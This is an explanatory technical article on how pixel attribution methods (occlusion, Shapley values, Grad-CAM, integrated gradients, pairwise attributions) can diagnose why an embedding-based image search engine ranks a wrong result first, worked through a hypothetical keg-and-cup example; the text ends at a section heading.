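# Diagnosing image search mistakes with pixel attributions: what the maps show when an engine matches objects by shape

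## How image search ranks results and where a mistake can arise

An image search engine takes a picture as its query and returns pictures from a database, with the closest match first. Shoppers use these engines to find a product they have photographed, mechanics use them to identify spare parts, and people browsing sites like Pinterest use them to find similar pictures. In the most common design, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the engine ranks the stored images by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

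An image search engine ranks results by a similarity score, a single number for each result. Suppose a shopper photographs a beer keg and the engine puts a tall cup above a second keg. The scores don't show which parts of the pictures ranked the cup higher. Pixel attribution methods try to fill this gap by computing maps that assign parts of the score to parts of the images. But a map can only account for the score, and many bad results have other causes, such as a missing product or a sloppy crop. A diagnosis therefore starts with how the engine computes the score and what else can go wrong.

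### From pictures to scores

In the most general terms, a search engine is a function that assigns a number to every pair of query and result. That is how Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, set up the problem before narrowing it to images. For images the function has two steps: the network computes the embeddings, and some simple arithmetic compares them. The usual choice is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

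q · r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Many engines rescale every embedding to length one before storing it. The dot product and cosine similarity are then equal, and Govindappa (2026) points out in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* that ranking by straight-line distance also gives the same order.

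A network first computes a vector for each small patch of the image, then merges these into one vector for the whole image. The simplest way to merge them is average pooling, which takes the mean of the patch vectors in each channel, where a channel is one position in the vector. Every patch has equal weight, and reordering the patch vectors would not change the result.

In a running example with invented numbers, each image has two patches and each vector has three channels. The first channel stands for an upright outline, the second for a metal surface, and the third for a valve. A negative entry in the third channel counts as evidence against a valve.

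| Image | First patch | Second patch | Average | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query keg | body (4, 2, 0) | top (0, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | – | – |
| Cup | body (6, 0, 0) | handle (0, 0, −2) | (3, 0, −1) | 5 | 0.645 |
| Second keg, lying down | body (0, 4, 0) | valve (0, 0, 4) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 | 0.577 |

The cup ranks first on both measures. Its upright outline adds 2 × 3 = 6, and its missing valve subtracts only 1. The second keg gets 2 for its metal and 2 for its valve, but nothing for its outline because it lies on its side. The keg and the cup are a hypothetical example, and no published study of a real engine appears to report this particular mistake. Real embeddings are also far longer (768 to 3,072 channels in the models that Govindappa compared), and their channels are unlabeled.

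Both measures rank the cup first here, but they can give different rankings. If every number in the second keg's vector were doubled, its dot product would rise to 8, above the cup's 5, while its cosine would stay at 0.577. An engine that ranks by raw dot product would then put the keg first, and one that ranks by cosine would still put the cup first. Anyone diagnosing an error has to know which measure the engine uses.

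The example uses average pooling because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Hamilton and colleagues also used it, with cosine similarity, for the engines in their experiments. Several recent systems combine patches differently, so a patch's share of the score no longer comes from simple averaging. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Pinterest, uses attention pooling, in which learned weights set how much each image patch and each piece of the accompanying text contributes to the final vector. The embedding models in *VIRTUE* (2025) and *PACE* (2026) build on vision-language models, which process images and text as one sequence, and use the network's internal state at the last position as the embedding.

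### What training counts as similar

Nobody programs the network with a definition of similarity. It comes from the training pairs. In contrastive training, the standard method, developers supply pairs that belong together and pairs that don't, and the training adjusts the network until the first kind score high and the second kind low. Beal and colleagues use a version that handles each pair separately. Leaving out a constant offset, the penalty for a pair with similarity score s is

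log(1 + e^(−z·t·s))

where z is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and t is a scaling factor. The penalty shrinks as matching pairs move together and as the rest move apart. Neither category nor shape appears anywhere in the formula. If the list of pairs puts kegs with cups, the network learns to place kegs near cups.

Engines in 2026 draw on three main families of model, which Govindappa's benchmark compares side by side:

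- Image-text encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, learn from pictures paired with their captions.
- Unified embedding models, such as Gemini Embedding 2, Cohere Embed v4 and Jina Embeddings v4, place text and images in one shared space, and some of them take in video or audio as well.
- Vision-only models, such as Meta's DINOv3, learn from images alone.

Image-text encoders are trained to compare pictures with captions, never with other pictures, so the similarity they compute between two pictures is something of a by-product. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models find one particular object among 100 million photographs, gives this as a likely reason for one of its results. When the researchers added a single linear layer to a frozen SigLIP model, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, and trained that layer on a million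 images labelled by object or fine-grained type, average precision rose from 19.6 to 28.9 percent. (Average precision is high when the right images sit near the top of the list.) A linear layer can only reweight and recombine numbers that the network already computes, so much of the information that separates one object from another was already there but had too little weight in the score. In the running example, this would correspond to a channel that detects the valve well but counts for too little.

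Companies usually train a general model further on their own data. *From Pixels to Purchase* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the engine of the furniture retailer Wayfair, which uses an OpenCLIP image-text model fine-tuned on tens of millions of product images. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at naming the product category only from 77.5 to 79.6 percent, but it raised the share of searches that ranked another photograph of the same product first from 41.8 to 56.4 percent.

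Pinterest trains on a different notion of similarity. Its users save images, called Pins, to themed boards, and Beal and colleagues take random walks through the network of Pins and boards to find images that tend to appear together. They trained the model on around 2.4 billion such pairs, alongside the usual pairs of image and text. Users might well save a keg and a cup to a board for a home bar, and enough boards like that would teach the model to treat the two as similar. With this objective and a new component that merges image and text, the share of searches that put the right Pin among the first ten results rose from 39.6 to 44.5 percent. The test counted a Pin as right if a user had saved it after starting from the query, so it rewards much the same behaviour as the training and provides little evidence about whether a search for a keg would find another keg. A second Pinterest paper,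 *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), compares this model with one trained on search clicks and reports that different training objectives lead to distinct retrieval behaviour on the same site.

### When a result is a mistake

Whether the cup is a mistake depends on what the user wants. A shopper looking for a keg has no use for it, but a designer collecting upright cylindrical forms may prefer it to a keg on its side. Beal and colleagues describe Pinterest's users as mainly looking for visual inspiration. Lyu and colleagues similarly note that someone who photographs a distinctive chair may want that exact chair or other furniture with the same "midcentury modern" look.

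Systems that identify particular objects have the strictest standard for a correct result. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues count a result as correct only if it shows an object indistinguishable from the one in the query and the two photographs show some of the same side of it. Govindappa, whose company nyris builds search for industrial parts, is nearly as strict, because a visually similar screw is useless to a mechanic who needs a particular one. By that standard, the company's own model, the best of those tested on a catalogue of tools and building materials, put the right product first for only 29 percent of customers' photographs. In most of the failures, the model presumably confused near-identical items rather than objects as different as a keg and a cup.

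Shops tend to grade more finely. *From Visual Similarity to Exact Match* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) grades results on Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, as exact, significant, similar or irrelevant. Its example of a plausible but wrong result is a 250-millilitre package that looks almost identical to the 200-millilitre one in the query. The paper also reports that no single ranking rule suits every search. The baseline system sorted results first by looks and then by attributes such as brand or volume, and put an exact match on top for 34.1 percent of queries. Changing the order of these two criteria to suit the type of query raised that share by a relative 13.2 percent, to between 38 and 39 percent.

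Lyu and colleagues rate each result separately on whether it belongs to the right category and whether it looks similar. In a test with 1,000 images, Wayfair's engine put an item of the right category first for 94.4 percent of queries, against 86.4 percent for Google Lens, but it put a visually similar item first for only 59.3 percent. By that count, category errors such as returning a cup for a keg are less common than results that don't look similar. A language model gave the ratings. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 255 pairs, but it was instructed to treat "extremely similar but in an irrelevant category" as a contradiction and revise its ratings. The procedure may therefore hide some of the errors of interest here, in which an object from the wrong category has a similar shape, such as a cup that looks like a keg.

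A workable definition of a retrieval mistake has to include the purpose of the search. A mistake occurs when an image that is wrong for that purpose ranks above a right one in the database. In the running example, the purpose is the shopper's, so the second keg is right and the cup is wrong.

### Checks to make before any map

The first check follows from the definition and is whether the database holds a right answer at all. An engine that ranks by nearness always returns the nearest item, so if the shop sells no kegs, a cup may be the closest match available. The right product may also be in the catalogue but excluded from the results. Wayfair's engine restricts each search by country before it compares any embeddings, so a keg that the shop doesn't sell in the customer's country will never appear, however well it matches. After the comparison, the engine also drops items that fail other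 business rules.

A result that looks wrong may also be correct but mislabeled. Govindappa notes that the images attached to a product often include logos, close-up details and packaging, so a picture of a cup could belong to the listing of a keg that comes with one. Research data can be mislabeled too. In their survey of earlier test sets, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues list one with correct answers that nobody had marked, another with wrong answers marked as correct, and two more that may contain unmarked correct answers. For their own test, they combined 100 million photographs collected in 2014 with objects that had not appeared in public before then, so that none of those photographs could be an unmarked correct answer. They even rejected a newly bought coaster because it carried a well-known van Gogh painting.

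The crop matters as much as the label. Most shopping engines first run a detector that cuts the objects out of the photograph, and the detector makes errors of its own. Lyu and colleagues tested theirs on the most prominent object in each of 29,777 room scenes, and it found 70.7 percent of them. Objects that are small in the frame are at a further disadvantage. *Find your Needle* (Green, Levy and colleagues, 2025), a study of searching for small objects in cluttered scenes, cites earlier evidence that image encoders favour large objects and reports that established retrieval methods did much worse on such scenes.

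Cropping can change which result ranks first. In the running example, if a loose crop of the query takes in two extra patches of steel counter, each with the vector (0, 4, 0), the query's average changes from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 2.5, 0.5), and the second keg now outscores the cup by 6 to 2.5. The right result ranks first because of the counter, but a different background could just as easily have put a wrong result first. Checking the exact crop that went into the network is therefore useful before attributing a mistake to the network.

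The index can also cause mistakes. Comparing a query with every stored embedding is slow when there are 200 million of them, as at Wayfair, so large engines use approximate search. Pinterest's engine uses HNSW, which follows links through a graph of neighbouring vectors, and Wayfair's uses Google's ScaNN, which works with compressed vectors. Either can miss an item that is closer than anything it returns. An engineer can check for this by computing the right item's score directly, or by searching the whole database without approximation, as Govindappa did for every model in the benchmark. If the second keg scores higher than the cup, the mistake came from the index, not the embedding.

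How an engine stores its embeddings can also change the scores. Beal and colleagues round each number in an embedding to one of 256 levels, and offer a shorter version that keeps only the first 64 of the embedding's 256 numbers. They report that rounding has a negligible effect on their overall results, but those are averages, so a few near-ties could still have changed places. The diagnosis should therefore use the embeddings the engine ranks with.

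Many engines also reorder the list after the similarity search. The Taobao system that Liu and colleagues describe sorts results into tiers by looks and attributes, and breaks ties with a prediction of what the customer will click or buy. In that system, a cup could rank first with a lower similarity score than the keg, and a map of the similarity score would not show why.

The last check is the margin, the score of the wrong result minus the score of the right one for the same query:

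margin = s(query, wrong) − s(query, right)

For the cup and the second keg, the margin is 5 − 4 = 1 by dot product and about 0.068 by cosine. A negative margin means that the embeddings gave the correct order and the error arose in some other part of the engine. If the margin is positive but tiny, a slightly different crop might reverse it, so the order is close to random and an elaborate explanation isn't worthwhile. There is no universal threshold for "tiny", because score ranges differ between models. A sensible test is to compare the margin with how much it changes when the same keg is photographed again or cropped a little tighter.

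Suppose the example passes every check: the second keg is in the database under the right name, both crops are tight, a full search returns the same order, and the margin stays close to 1 across several photographs of the query. The cause then lies in the embeddings, and it makes sense to ask which image regions produced the score.

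## Computing which regions raised the score

The cup outranked the second keg by 5 to 4. A first-order attribution divides one of these scores, such as the cup's 5, among the regions of one image. Some methods cover a region and measure how the score changes. Others calculate the shares from the network's internal values, which is faster but requires access to those values. The methods can give different results for the same pair of images, so it helps to know how each one works.

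### Why a classifier's heatmap does not answer the question

Researchers developed most heatmap methods for classifiers, networks that sort images into a fixed list of categories. A classifier computes a score for every category, and the heatmap shows which regions raised one category's score. An embedding network has no category scores. If an engineer ran a separate classifier on the cup, its heatmap for "cup" would probably highlight the handle, because a handle sets cups apart from other upright cylinders. In the running example, however, the handle lowered the cup's similarity to the keg. *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Dong, Collins and Hoogs, 2019) therefore calls a region's effect on the classification probability irrelevant to image similarity.

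A similarity score also depends on two images. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) note in *Why do These Match?* that replacing one image of a pair can change which features of the other matter. If the query were a teapot, the cup's handle might well raise the score.

Two workarounds keep the classifier's approach but replace the missing category score. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) represents each category by a typical vector and uses the dot product of that vector with the image's embedding. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, use the training penalty for a triplet, which consists of an image, a second from the same category and a third from a different one. They average over 50 triplets for each training image and keep only the 50 most heavily weighted of 2,048 channels. A new image has no triplet, so they use the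 weights of its nearest neighbour in the training set. On bird photographs, the share of the heatmap inside the box around the bird rose from 0.615 with a single triplet to 0.760. A uniform map would score 0.543.

In *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020) object that borrowed weights explain why the training images resemble each other, not why the two images being compared do. The objection is fair for diagnosing a search error, because both workarounds produce a map of one image, and the cup's map would be the same for every query.

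### Covering one region at a time

The most direct method is occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how the score changes. Dong and colleagues apply it to search as follows:

1. Embed the query and the result, and record the distance D between them.
2. Set a small square of the result's pixels to zero.
3. Embed the altered result and record the new distance D′.
4. Credit the covered pixels with D′ − D, or with zero if the distance fell.
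5. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole image. A pixel's final value is the average over all the squares that covered it.

In their user study, the square measured 20 by 20 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the square has 52 positions in each direction, which gives 2,704 altered images to embed. The query's embedding stays the same. The method treats the network as a black box, and Dong and colleagues ran it with two networks and two distance measures.

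The running example has only two regions to cover, the cup's body and its handle. Setting the body to zero changes the average vector from (3, 0, −1) to (0, 0, −1) and lowers its dot product with the query from 5 to −1, so the body contributed 6. Setting the handle to zero changes the average to (3, 0, 0) and raises the score to 6, so the handle contributed −1. The two contributions add up to 5, the cup's whole score.

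The regions' effects no longer add up to the score if the engine ranks by cosine. Covering the body lowers the cosine from 0.645 to −0.408, so the body's effect is 1.054. Covering the handle raises it to 0.816, so the handle's effect is −0.171. These effects sum to 0.883, well above the actual score of 0.645. Cosine divides by the length of the cup's vector, and covering either region changes that length, so the effect of one region depends on whether the other is visible.

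The same problem occurs in real images when two regions hold the same evidence. If a keg has two identical valves and the network responds to the strongest one, covering either valve alone leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both a value of zero. Each value in an occlusion map measures how the score changes when only that region is covered, so reading the values as percentages of the score is a mistake.

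Step 4 also discards information by replacing negative effects with zero, so the cup's handle would look the same as an empty background. Keeping the sign is better for diagnosis, because a region that lowered the wrong result's score is a clue to which features the engine detected.

The covered area need not be a square. *CheXtriev* (2026), a search system for chest X-rays, covers predefined anatomical regions of the retrieved image and measures the drop in cosine similarity. An engineer studying the cup could similarly cover the body, the handle and the background, given a reliable way to outline them. This takes far fewer passes through the network and ties each result to a named part, but it can't reveal an influence that cuts across the chosen regions.

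### Sharing out the whole score

Shapley values solve the problem of effects that don't add up. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a company's profit among employees whose contributions depend on who else is there. In image search, the regions take the employees' place and the similarity score is the profit. Hamilton and colleagues write the value of a set of regions S as

v(S) = d(x, mask(y, S))

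where x is the query, y is the result and d is the function that compares them. Here d is the similarity score, and the masked image shows the regions in S and replaces all others with a baseline, such as blur or grey. If all the regions appear one after another in random order, each one changes the score by some amount when its turn comes. A region's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

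φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i, and n is the number of regions. Only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once:

- **Symmetry:** Two regions with the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- **Dummy:** A region that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** If a score is the sum of two other scores, a region's share is the sum of its shares in those two.
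- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully masked one.

The cup has four sets of regions to score under cosine. The full image scores 0.645, the body alone 0.816 and the handle alone −0.408. The fourth set is empty, and its cosine is undefined because a baseline of zeros gives a vector with no direction. If the engineer sets this score to 0, the body adds 0.816 when it comes first and 1.054 when it comes second, for an average of 0.935. The handle adds −0.408 when it comes first and −0.171 when it comes second, for an average of −0.290. The two averages sum to the full image's score of 0.645, as the efficiency axiom requires.

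An image with 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of regions, about a quadrillion, which is too many to score. Software instead draws random sets, scores each one and fits a weighted linear model with one coefficient per region. With suitable weights, the coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of samples grows. Hamilton and colleagues used 5,000 samples per map for this method, known as Kernel SHAP. They used the same number for LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model but weights the samples differently and does not guarantee that the shares add up.

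Another problem is that many of the samples hide most of the image, and the network was not trained on such pictures. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compare images with text and proposes a different average to reduce this problem. Each region stays visible with probability p, so a p above one half favours pictures that are mostly intact. As p approaches 1, a region's individual value approaches its plain occlusion effect. The weighted average keeps symmetry, dummy and linearity. It gives up efficiency in exchange for samples that look more like real images, so the regions' shares may no longer add up to the score.

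### A shortcut for average pooling

An engine that uses average pooling and ranks by dot product needs no sampling, because its score is already a sum with one term for each location. For a grid of patch vectors with H rows and W columns, the Shapley value of the location in row h and column w is

φ(h, w) = (1/HW) · Σ q̄(c) · [ y(c, h, w) − b(c, h, w) ]

The sum runs over the channels c, q̄ is the query's average vector, y is the result's patch vector and b is the baseline's. Hamilton and colleagues call the resulting picture a search activation map. In their proof, the linearity axiom splits the score into its separate terms. The dummy axiom assigns each term to one location, and the efficiency axiom gives that location the term's value minus its value under the baseline.

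For the cup, HW is 2. With a baseline of zeros, the body gets ½ × (2 × 6) = 6 and the handle gets ½ × (1 × −2) = −1. Without the division by length, each patch has the same effect whether or not the other is present, so these values match the occlusion effects. The handle's share comes entirely from the valve channel.

Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, had already derived this map without the baseline term. They started from class activation maps, which split a classifier's score by location in the same way, and replaced the classifier's category weights with the second image's embedding. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) applies their formula to handwriting samples.

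Zhu and colleagues use cosine similarity and divide every share by the lengths of the two embeddings. The cup's body then gets 0.775 and its handle −0.129. These add up to the cosine of 0.645, but this calculation treats the length of the cup's vector as fixed, although it depends on both patches. The Shapley values of 0.935 and −0.290 account for this dependence. Hamilton and colleagues therefore note that the shortcut breaks the axioms under cosine, and they return to sampling, but over regions of the feature map instead of the image.

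The shortcut can be extended to some other designs. Zhu and colleagues combine any linear layers after the pooling step into a single matrix and apply it to each location's vector before comparing. For max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each channel, they give all of a channel's credit to the location with that response. They approximate other nonlinear steps as linear, which can be inaccurate when the function curves sharply. The attention pooling in Pinterest's PinCLIP is harder to handle because changing one patch can change the weights of all the others.

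### Following the gradient

Grad-CAM, the best-known heatmap method for classifiers, uses gradients instead of covering anything. A gradient measures how much the score would change if an internal value increased slightly. For a similarity score s and a feature map A with channels k, the method has two steps:

α(k) = average over all locations of ∂s/∂A(k)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) · A(i, j, k))

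The first step gives every channel a weight, and the second adds up the weighted channels at each location and drops negative totals. This requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network. *InfoCIR* (2026), a tool for searches that combine an image with text, includes a method related to Grad-CAM in its interface and overlays the heatmap on the reference image or any result.

With average pooling and a dot product, Grad-CAM gives the cup's body and handle the same values as the shortcut does, up to a constant factor, and then sets the handle's negative value to zero. The gradient of the dot product weights the three channels in proportion to the query's vector, 2:1:1, so the upright outline counts most. The gradient of the cosine weights them 1:2:3, so the outline counts least, because the cup's vector already points mostly along the outline channel and strengthening that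 channel further would hardly change the vector's direction.

Before Grad-CAM drops the negative value, the body gets 0.194 and the handle −0.194, which add up to zero. This happens with any pair, because changing a vector's length doesn't change its cosine. The gradient shows how to increase the similarity from its current value, but diagnosing a mistake requires explaining how the similarity reached that value.

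Zhu and colleagues derived a general result showing that normalising the embeddings puts less weight on the dominant channels and scatters the map. They also measured the effect on bird photographs by drawing a box around the hottest area of each map and counting it as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a hand-drawn box around the bird. Grad-CAM located 16.7 percent of the birds when applied to the cosine and 48.3 percent when it used the gradient from before normalisation. Their own decomposition located 50.6 percent. An engineer using Grad-CAM on an engine that ranks by cosine should therefore check which score the software differentiates.

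Integrated gradients avoid judging the whole score by its slope at a single point. The method starts from a baseline and blends in the actual image in small steps, adding up the gradients along the way. For a location i in the feature map,

IG(i) = Σ [ y(c, i) − b(c, i) ] · ∫ ∂s/∂y(c, i) dα

with the sum over the channels, and the integral running from α = 0, the pure baseline, to α = 1, the full image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, proves that the shares add up to the difference between the two scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several proofs that single out integrated gradients from a short list of axioms, and adds that each one fixes the type of method and the path from the baseline in advance. The axioms therefore don't relieve the engineer of choosing a baseline.

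The method works poorly for image search when applied to pixels. Hamilton and colleagues say this is because trained networks hardly react to small changes in single pixels, so the gradients are uninformative. They apply the method to the final feature map instead, and prove that Grad-CAM matches a one-step version of this approach only if the gradient is the same at every location.

Under cosine, the path can't start from zeros because the score is undefined there. Suppose the baseline is a plain grey image, and the network encodes each grey patch as slightly metallic, with the vector (0, 1, 0). Integrated gradients then give the cup's body 0.633 and its handle −0.395. The Shapley values from the same baseline are 0.646 and −0.409, so integrated gradients, which need less computation, come close here. Both pairs add up to 0.237, the cup's cosine of 0.645 minus the grey image's 0.408.

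### Weighting channels by how closely they agree

Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, take a different approach and weight each channel by how closely the two embeddings agree on it. If q(n) and r(n) are the two entries in channel n, and D is the sum of the squared differences over all N channels, the weight is

ω(n) = [ D − (q(n) − r(n))² ] / [ (N − 1) · D ]

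The method rescales the weights so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, multiplies each channel of the feature map by its weight, and adds up the channels at every location to produce a Similar Feature Activation Map. The method needs no gradients and works with straight-line distance as well as cosine similarity, for which it first scales the embeddings to length one. Zheng and colleagues had used a related weight, one minus the absolute difference, as a step towards a gradient map.

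For the keg and the cup under cosine, the three weights are 0.49, 0.38 and 0.13, which rescale to 1, 0.71 and 0. The cup's body gets 1 × 6 = 6, and its handle gets 0 × −2 = 0. The map correctly marks the body as the place where the images agree. It doesn't show that the handle counted against the match, because rescaling always gives a weight of zero to the channel where the embeddings disagree most.

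The weight also reflects how closely a channel's two entries agree, rather than how much the channel adds to the cosine. A channel with entries of 0.1 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 but gets a higher weight than one with 0.9 and 0.5, which adds 0.45. Liao and colleagues argue that the weight rises with the product of the two entries, but this is true only if the sum of their squares stays the same. Their map is therefore better read as showing where the images have features in common than as a breakdown of the score.

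The method located birds in photographs more accurately than the alternatives in two models. In a retrieval model that uses cosine similarity, the hottest area of its map matched the bird's bounding box in 69.1 percent of cases, compared with 60.3 percent for the best of four other methods and 58.8 percent for Zhu and colleagues' decomposition. In a model that classifies birds by straight-line distance, it matched in 69.7 percent of cases, compared with 62.3 percent for the next-best method.

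The size of that lead is uncertain, because Liao and colleagues counted a pixel as hot above 0.2 for every method, and Zhu and colleagues had found that the best cut-off varies widely between methods. In their experiment, the decomposition found 19.8 percent of the birds at 0.2 and 50.6 percent at 0.4. A map also scores well on this test if it covers the bird, whether or not the network relied on the bird, so the test cannot replace checking how well the map predicts the model's behaviour.

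### Choices that change the map

An engineer first has to decide which image to divide into regions. Dong and colleagues cover parts of the result, but the same methods also work on the query and show how each of its regions affected the score. In the keg photograph, the shortcut gives the body a share of 6 and the top, which holds the evidence for a valve, a share of −1. The valve in the query therefore lowered the cup's score, but not by enough to offset the body. Computing both maps is worthwhile because a strong negative share in the query shows that the engine detected evidence against the match, but other regions outweighed it.

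Covering parts of both images at once is less useful. Plummer and colleagues give the example of two garments that match if both have a special button or if neither does. Covering one button lowers the score, but covering both leaves it high, so the two measurements conflict. In their tests, the maps usually predicted the score better when the other image stayed intact. Covering both also takes more computation, because every masked version of one image has to be compared with every masked version of the other.

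Large regions blur the location of an effect, and small ones may change the score too little to measure. Plummer and colleagues used 625 overlapping windows that each covered about 12 percent of the image, according to their paper's supplement. By comparison, a 20-pixel square covers less than 1 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The researchers also tried 2,000 random masks made from an 8-by-8 grid and found that these worked much better than a similar number of sliding windows.

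Superpixels are patches of similar colour that follow the visible parts of an object. Hamilton and colleagues divided each image into about 50 of them. But Plummer and colleagues suspect that superpixels are a poor fit when the evidence lies along an outline, such as the cut of a dress. This matters for the cup, because its outline may have raised the score.

The feature grid limits the map's resolution. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, ResNet-50, a common image network, ends in a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid smoothly, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Each cell's vector also contains information from the surrounding image, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the evidence came from the pixels directly beneath it.

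The baseline needs the most care, because every share is relative to it. With a baseline of zeros, the shortcut gave the cup's body 6 and its handle −1. With the slightly metallic grey, it gives them 5.5 and −1.5, because it now subtracts the grey's metallic contribution from each patch's share.

Blur is a particularly poor baseline for testing whether shape caused the match, because it removes fine texture but leaves a rough outline. If a blurred cup body still has the vector (4, 0, 0), its share falls from 6 to ½ × (12 − 8) = 2, because most of the outline survives in the baseline. A low value in a map with a blur baseline is therefore weak evidence that the outline didn't matter. Hamilton and colleagues used a 25-pixel blur for most of their methods and the image's average colour for occlusion and LIME. The baseline can also be another image, such as the right result, in which case the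 map compares the two images.

No fill is neutral for every network. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) covered one quarter of four-picture collages with six different fills and measured how far the embeddings moved from those of ordinary collages. Heavy blur moved the embeddings least for the DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks, but most for ConvNeXt and ViT. Random fill was by far the worst for SigLIP, scoring 2.55, compared with 1.39 for the quarter's average colour.

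Roberts and colleagues get smaller shifts on all six networks by removing a concept from the embedding. This mainly explains which concept mattered, and locating it takes a separate step. With pixel masks, a practical precaution is to repeat the map with two or three fills and rely only on regions whose share keeps the same sign and a similar size.

The remaining choice depends on computing time and access to the model. The table gives the cup's shares under cosine similarity and the approximate computation needed for one map of a real image.

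| Method | Baseline | Body | Handle | Sum | Passes through the network | Needs internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | 1.054 | −0.171 | 0.883 | hundreds to thousands | no |
| Shapley values, by sampling | zeros | 0.935 | −0.290 | 0.645 | about 5,000 | no |
| Search activation map, divided by lengths | zeros | 0.775 | −0.129 | 0.645 | one per image | yes |
| Grad-CAM, negatives kept | none | 0.194 | −0.194 | 0 | one forward, one backward | yes |
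| Integrated gradients on features | grey | 0.633 | −0.395 | 0.237 | about 100 | yes |

Running thousands of passes is practical for a single error. Plummer and colleagues report 0.2 seconds per map for the sliding window and 0.3 seconds for random masks, rising to 2.5 and 5.8 seconds when they covered parts of both images. Integrated gradients on features avoid most of this computation, which matters more when mapping every error in a large log.

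If a supplier's interface returns only embeddings, the engineer can cover regions and sample Shapley values but can't compute any of the other maps. With full access, it makes sense to start with the fast map that fits the engine's pooling and score, then cover the two or three regions it marks most strongly to check whether the score changes.

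## Finding which part of the query was matched to which part of the result

First-order maps can mark a region in each image without showing whether the network matched the two regions to each other. In the running example, the keg's map gives its body 6 and its top −1, and the cup's map gives its body 6 and its handle −1. The network did match the two bodies, as anyone looking at both maps would guess, but the maps don't prove it. They would look the same if the keg's body had contributed only 3 with the cup's body and 3 with the cup's handle, and the keg's top had contributed 3 with the cup's body and −4 with the cup's handle.

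A second-order attribution removes the ambiguity by giving every pair of regions its own share of the score. For the keg and the cup, it is a table with four entries:

| | Cup body | Cup handle | Keg's first-order map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keg body | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Keg top | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cup's first-order map | 6 | −1 | 5 (the score) |

The first-order maps are the totals of the rows and columns. Adding up a row hides which part of the other image each contribution came from, and this matters more in cluttered photographs. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of two scenes of people playing with dogs, arranged differently. The people match the people and the dogs match the dogs, but a heatmap merges these matches into one bright area.

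### Why the score splits into pairs

With average pooling, the dot product of two embeddings equals the average of the dot products of all their patch pairs. If each image has n patches,

q̄ · r̄ = (1/n²) Σ qᵢ · rⱼ

where the sum runs over every patch i of the query and every patch j of the result. The keg's body (4, 2, 0) and the cup's body (6, 0, 0) have a dot product of 24, and dividing by 4 gives 6. The keg's top (0, 0, 2) and the cup's handle (0, 0, −2) give −4, or −1 after the division. The other two pairs have no active channel in common and contribute nothing.

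Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the same fact in a more general form. If the embedding is a linear function of the input, with a weight vector W(i) for each input feature i, the score is

s(x, y) = Σ [ W(i) · W(j) ] · x(i) · y(j)

Every term in the score multiplies a feature of one image by a feature of the other, so no part of the score depends on one image alone. But a deep network isn't linear in its pixels, and the methods below handle this in different ways.

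For an engine with average pooling and a dot product, the table needs no approximation as long as its regions are cells of the final feature map. Hamilton and colleagues derive its entries from game theory and include a baseline for each image, a for the query x and b for the result y. Their formula simplifies to

φ(i, j) = (1/n²) Σ [ x(c, i) − a(c, i) ] · [ y(c, j) − b(c, j) ]

with the sum running over the channels c. With baselines of zero, this gives the table above. With the slightly metallic grey (0, 1, 0) in both images, the entry for the two bodies becomes 5.75 and the entry for the top and the handle −0.75. The keg's body and the cup's handle get −0.25, and the keg's top and the cup's body get 0.25.

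These entries still add up to 5, but only by coincidence. In general, their total is the score, minus the scores of query against grey and grey against result, plus the score of grey against grey. For the second keg, this is 4 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 2, half of its score. Much of the credit for metal goes to the grey baseline, which makes the right result look weaker than it is. An engineer should therefore compare the table's total with the score before reading individual entries.

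An entry also doesn't show what two regions have in common. In the example, the whole 6 comes from the outline channel, but real channels have no labels. Roberts and colleagues likewise note that it is hard to tell from attribution maps whether texture, shape or colour drives similarity.

Patch matching looks much like a second-order attribution, but it only shows which patches resemble each other. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025), a paper on image generation, pairs patches from two photographs of birds or elephants by choosing the partner with the highest cosine similarity, and reports that DINOv2 features reliably match corresponding parts this way. These matches needn't show what produced the engine's score, especially if attention pooling gives some patches almost no weight.

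### Covering regions in both images

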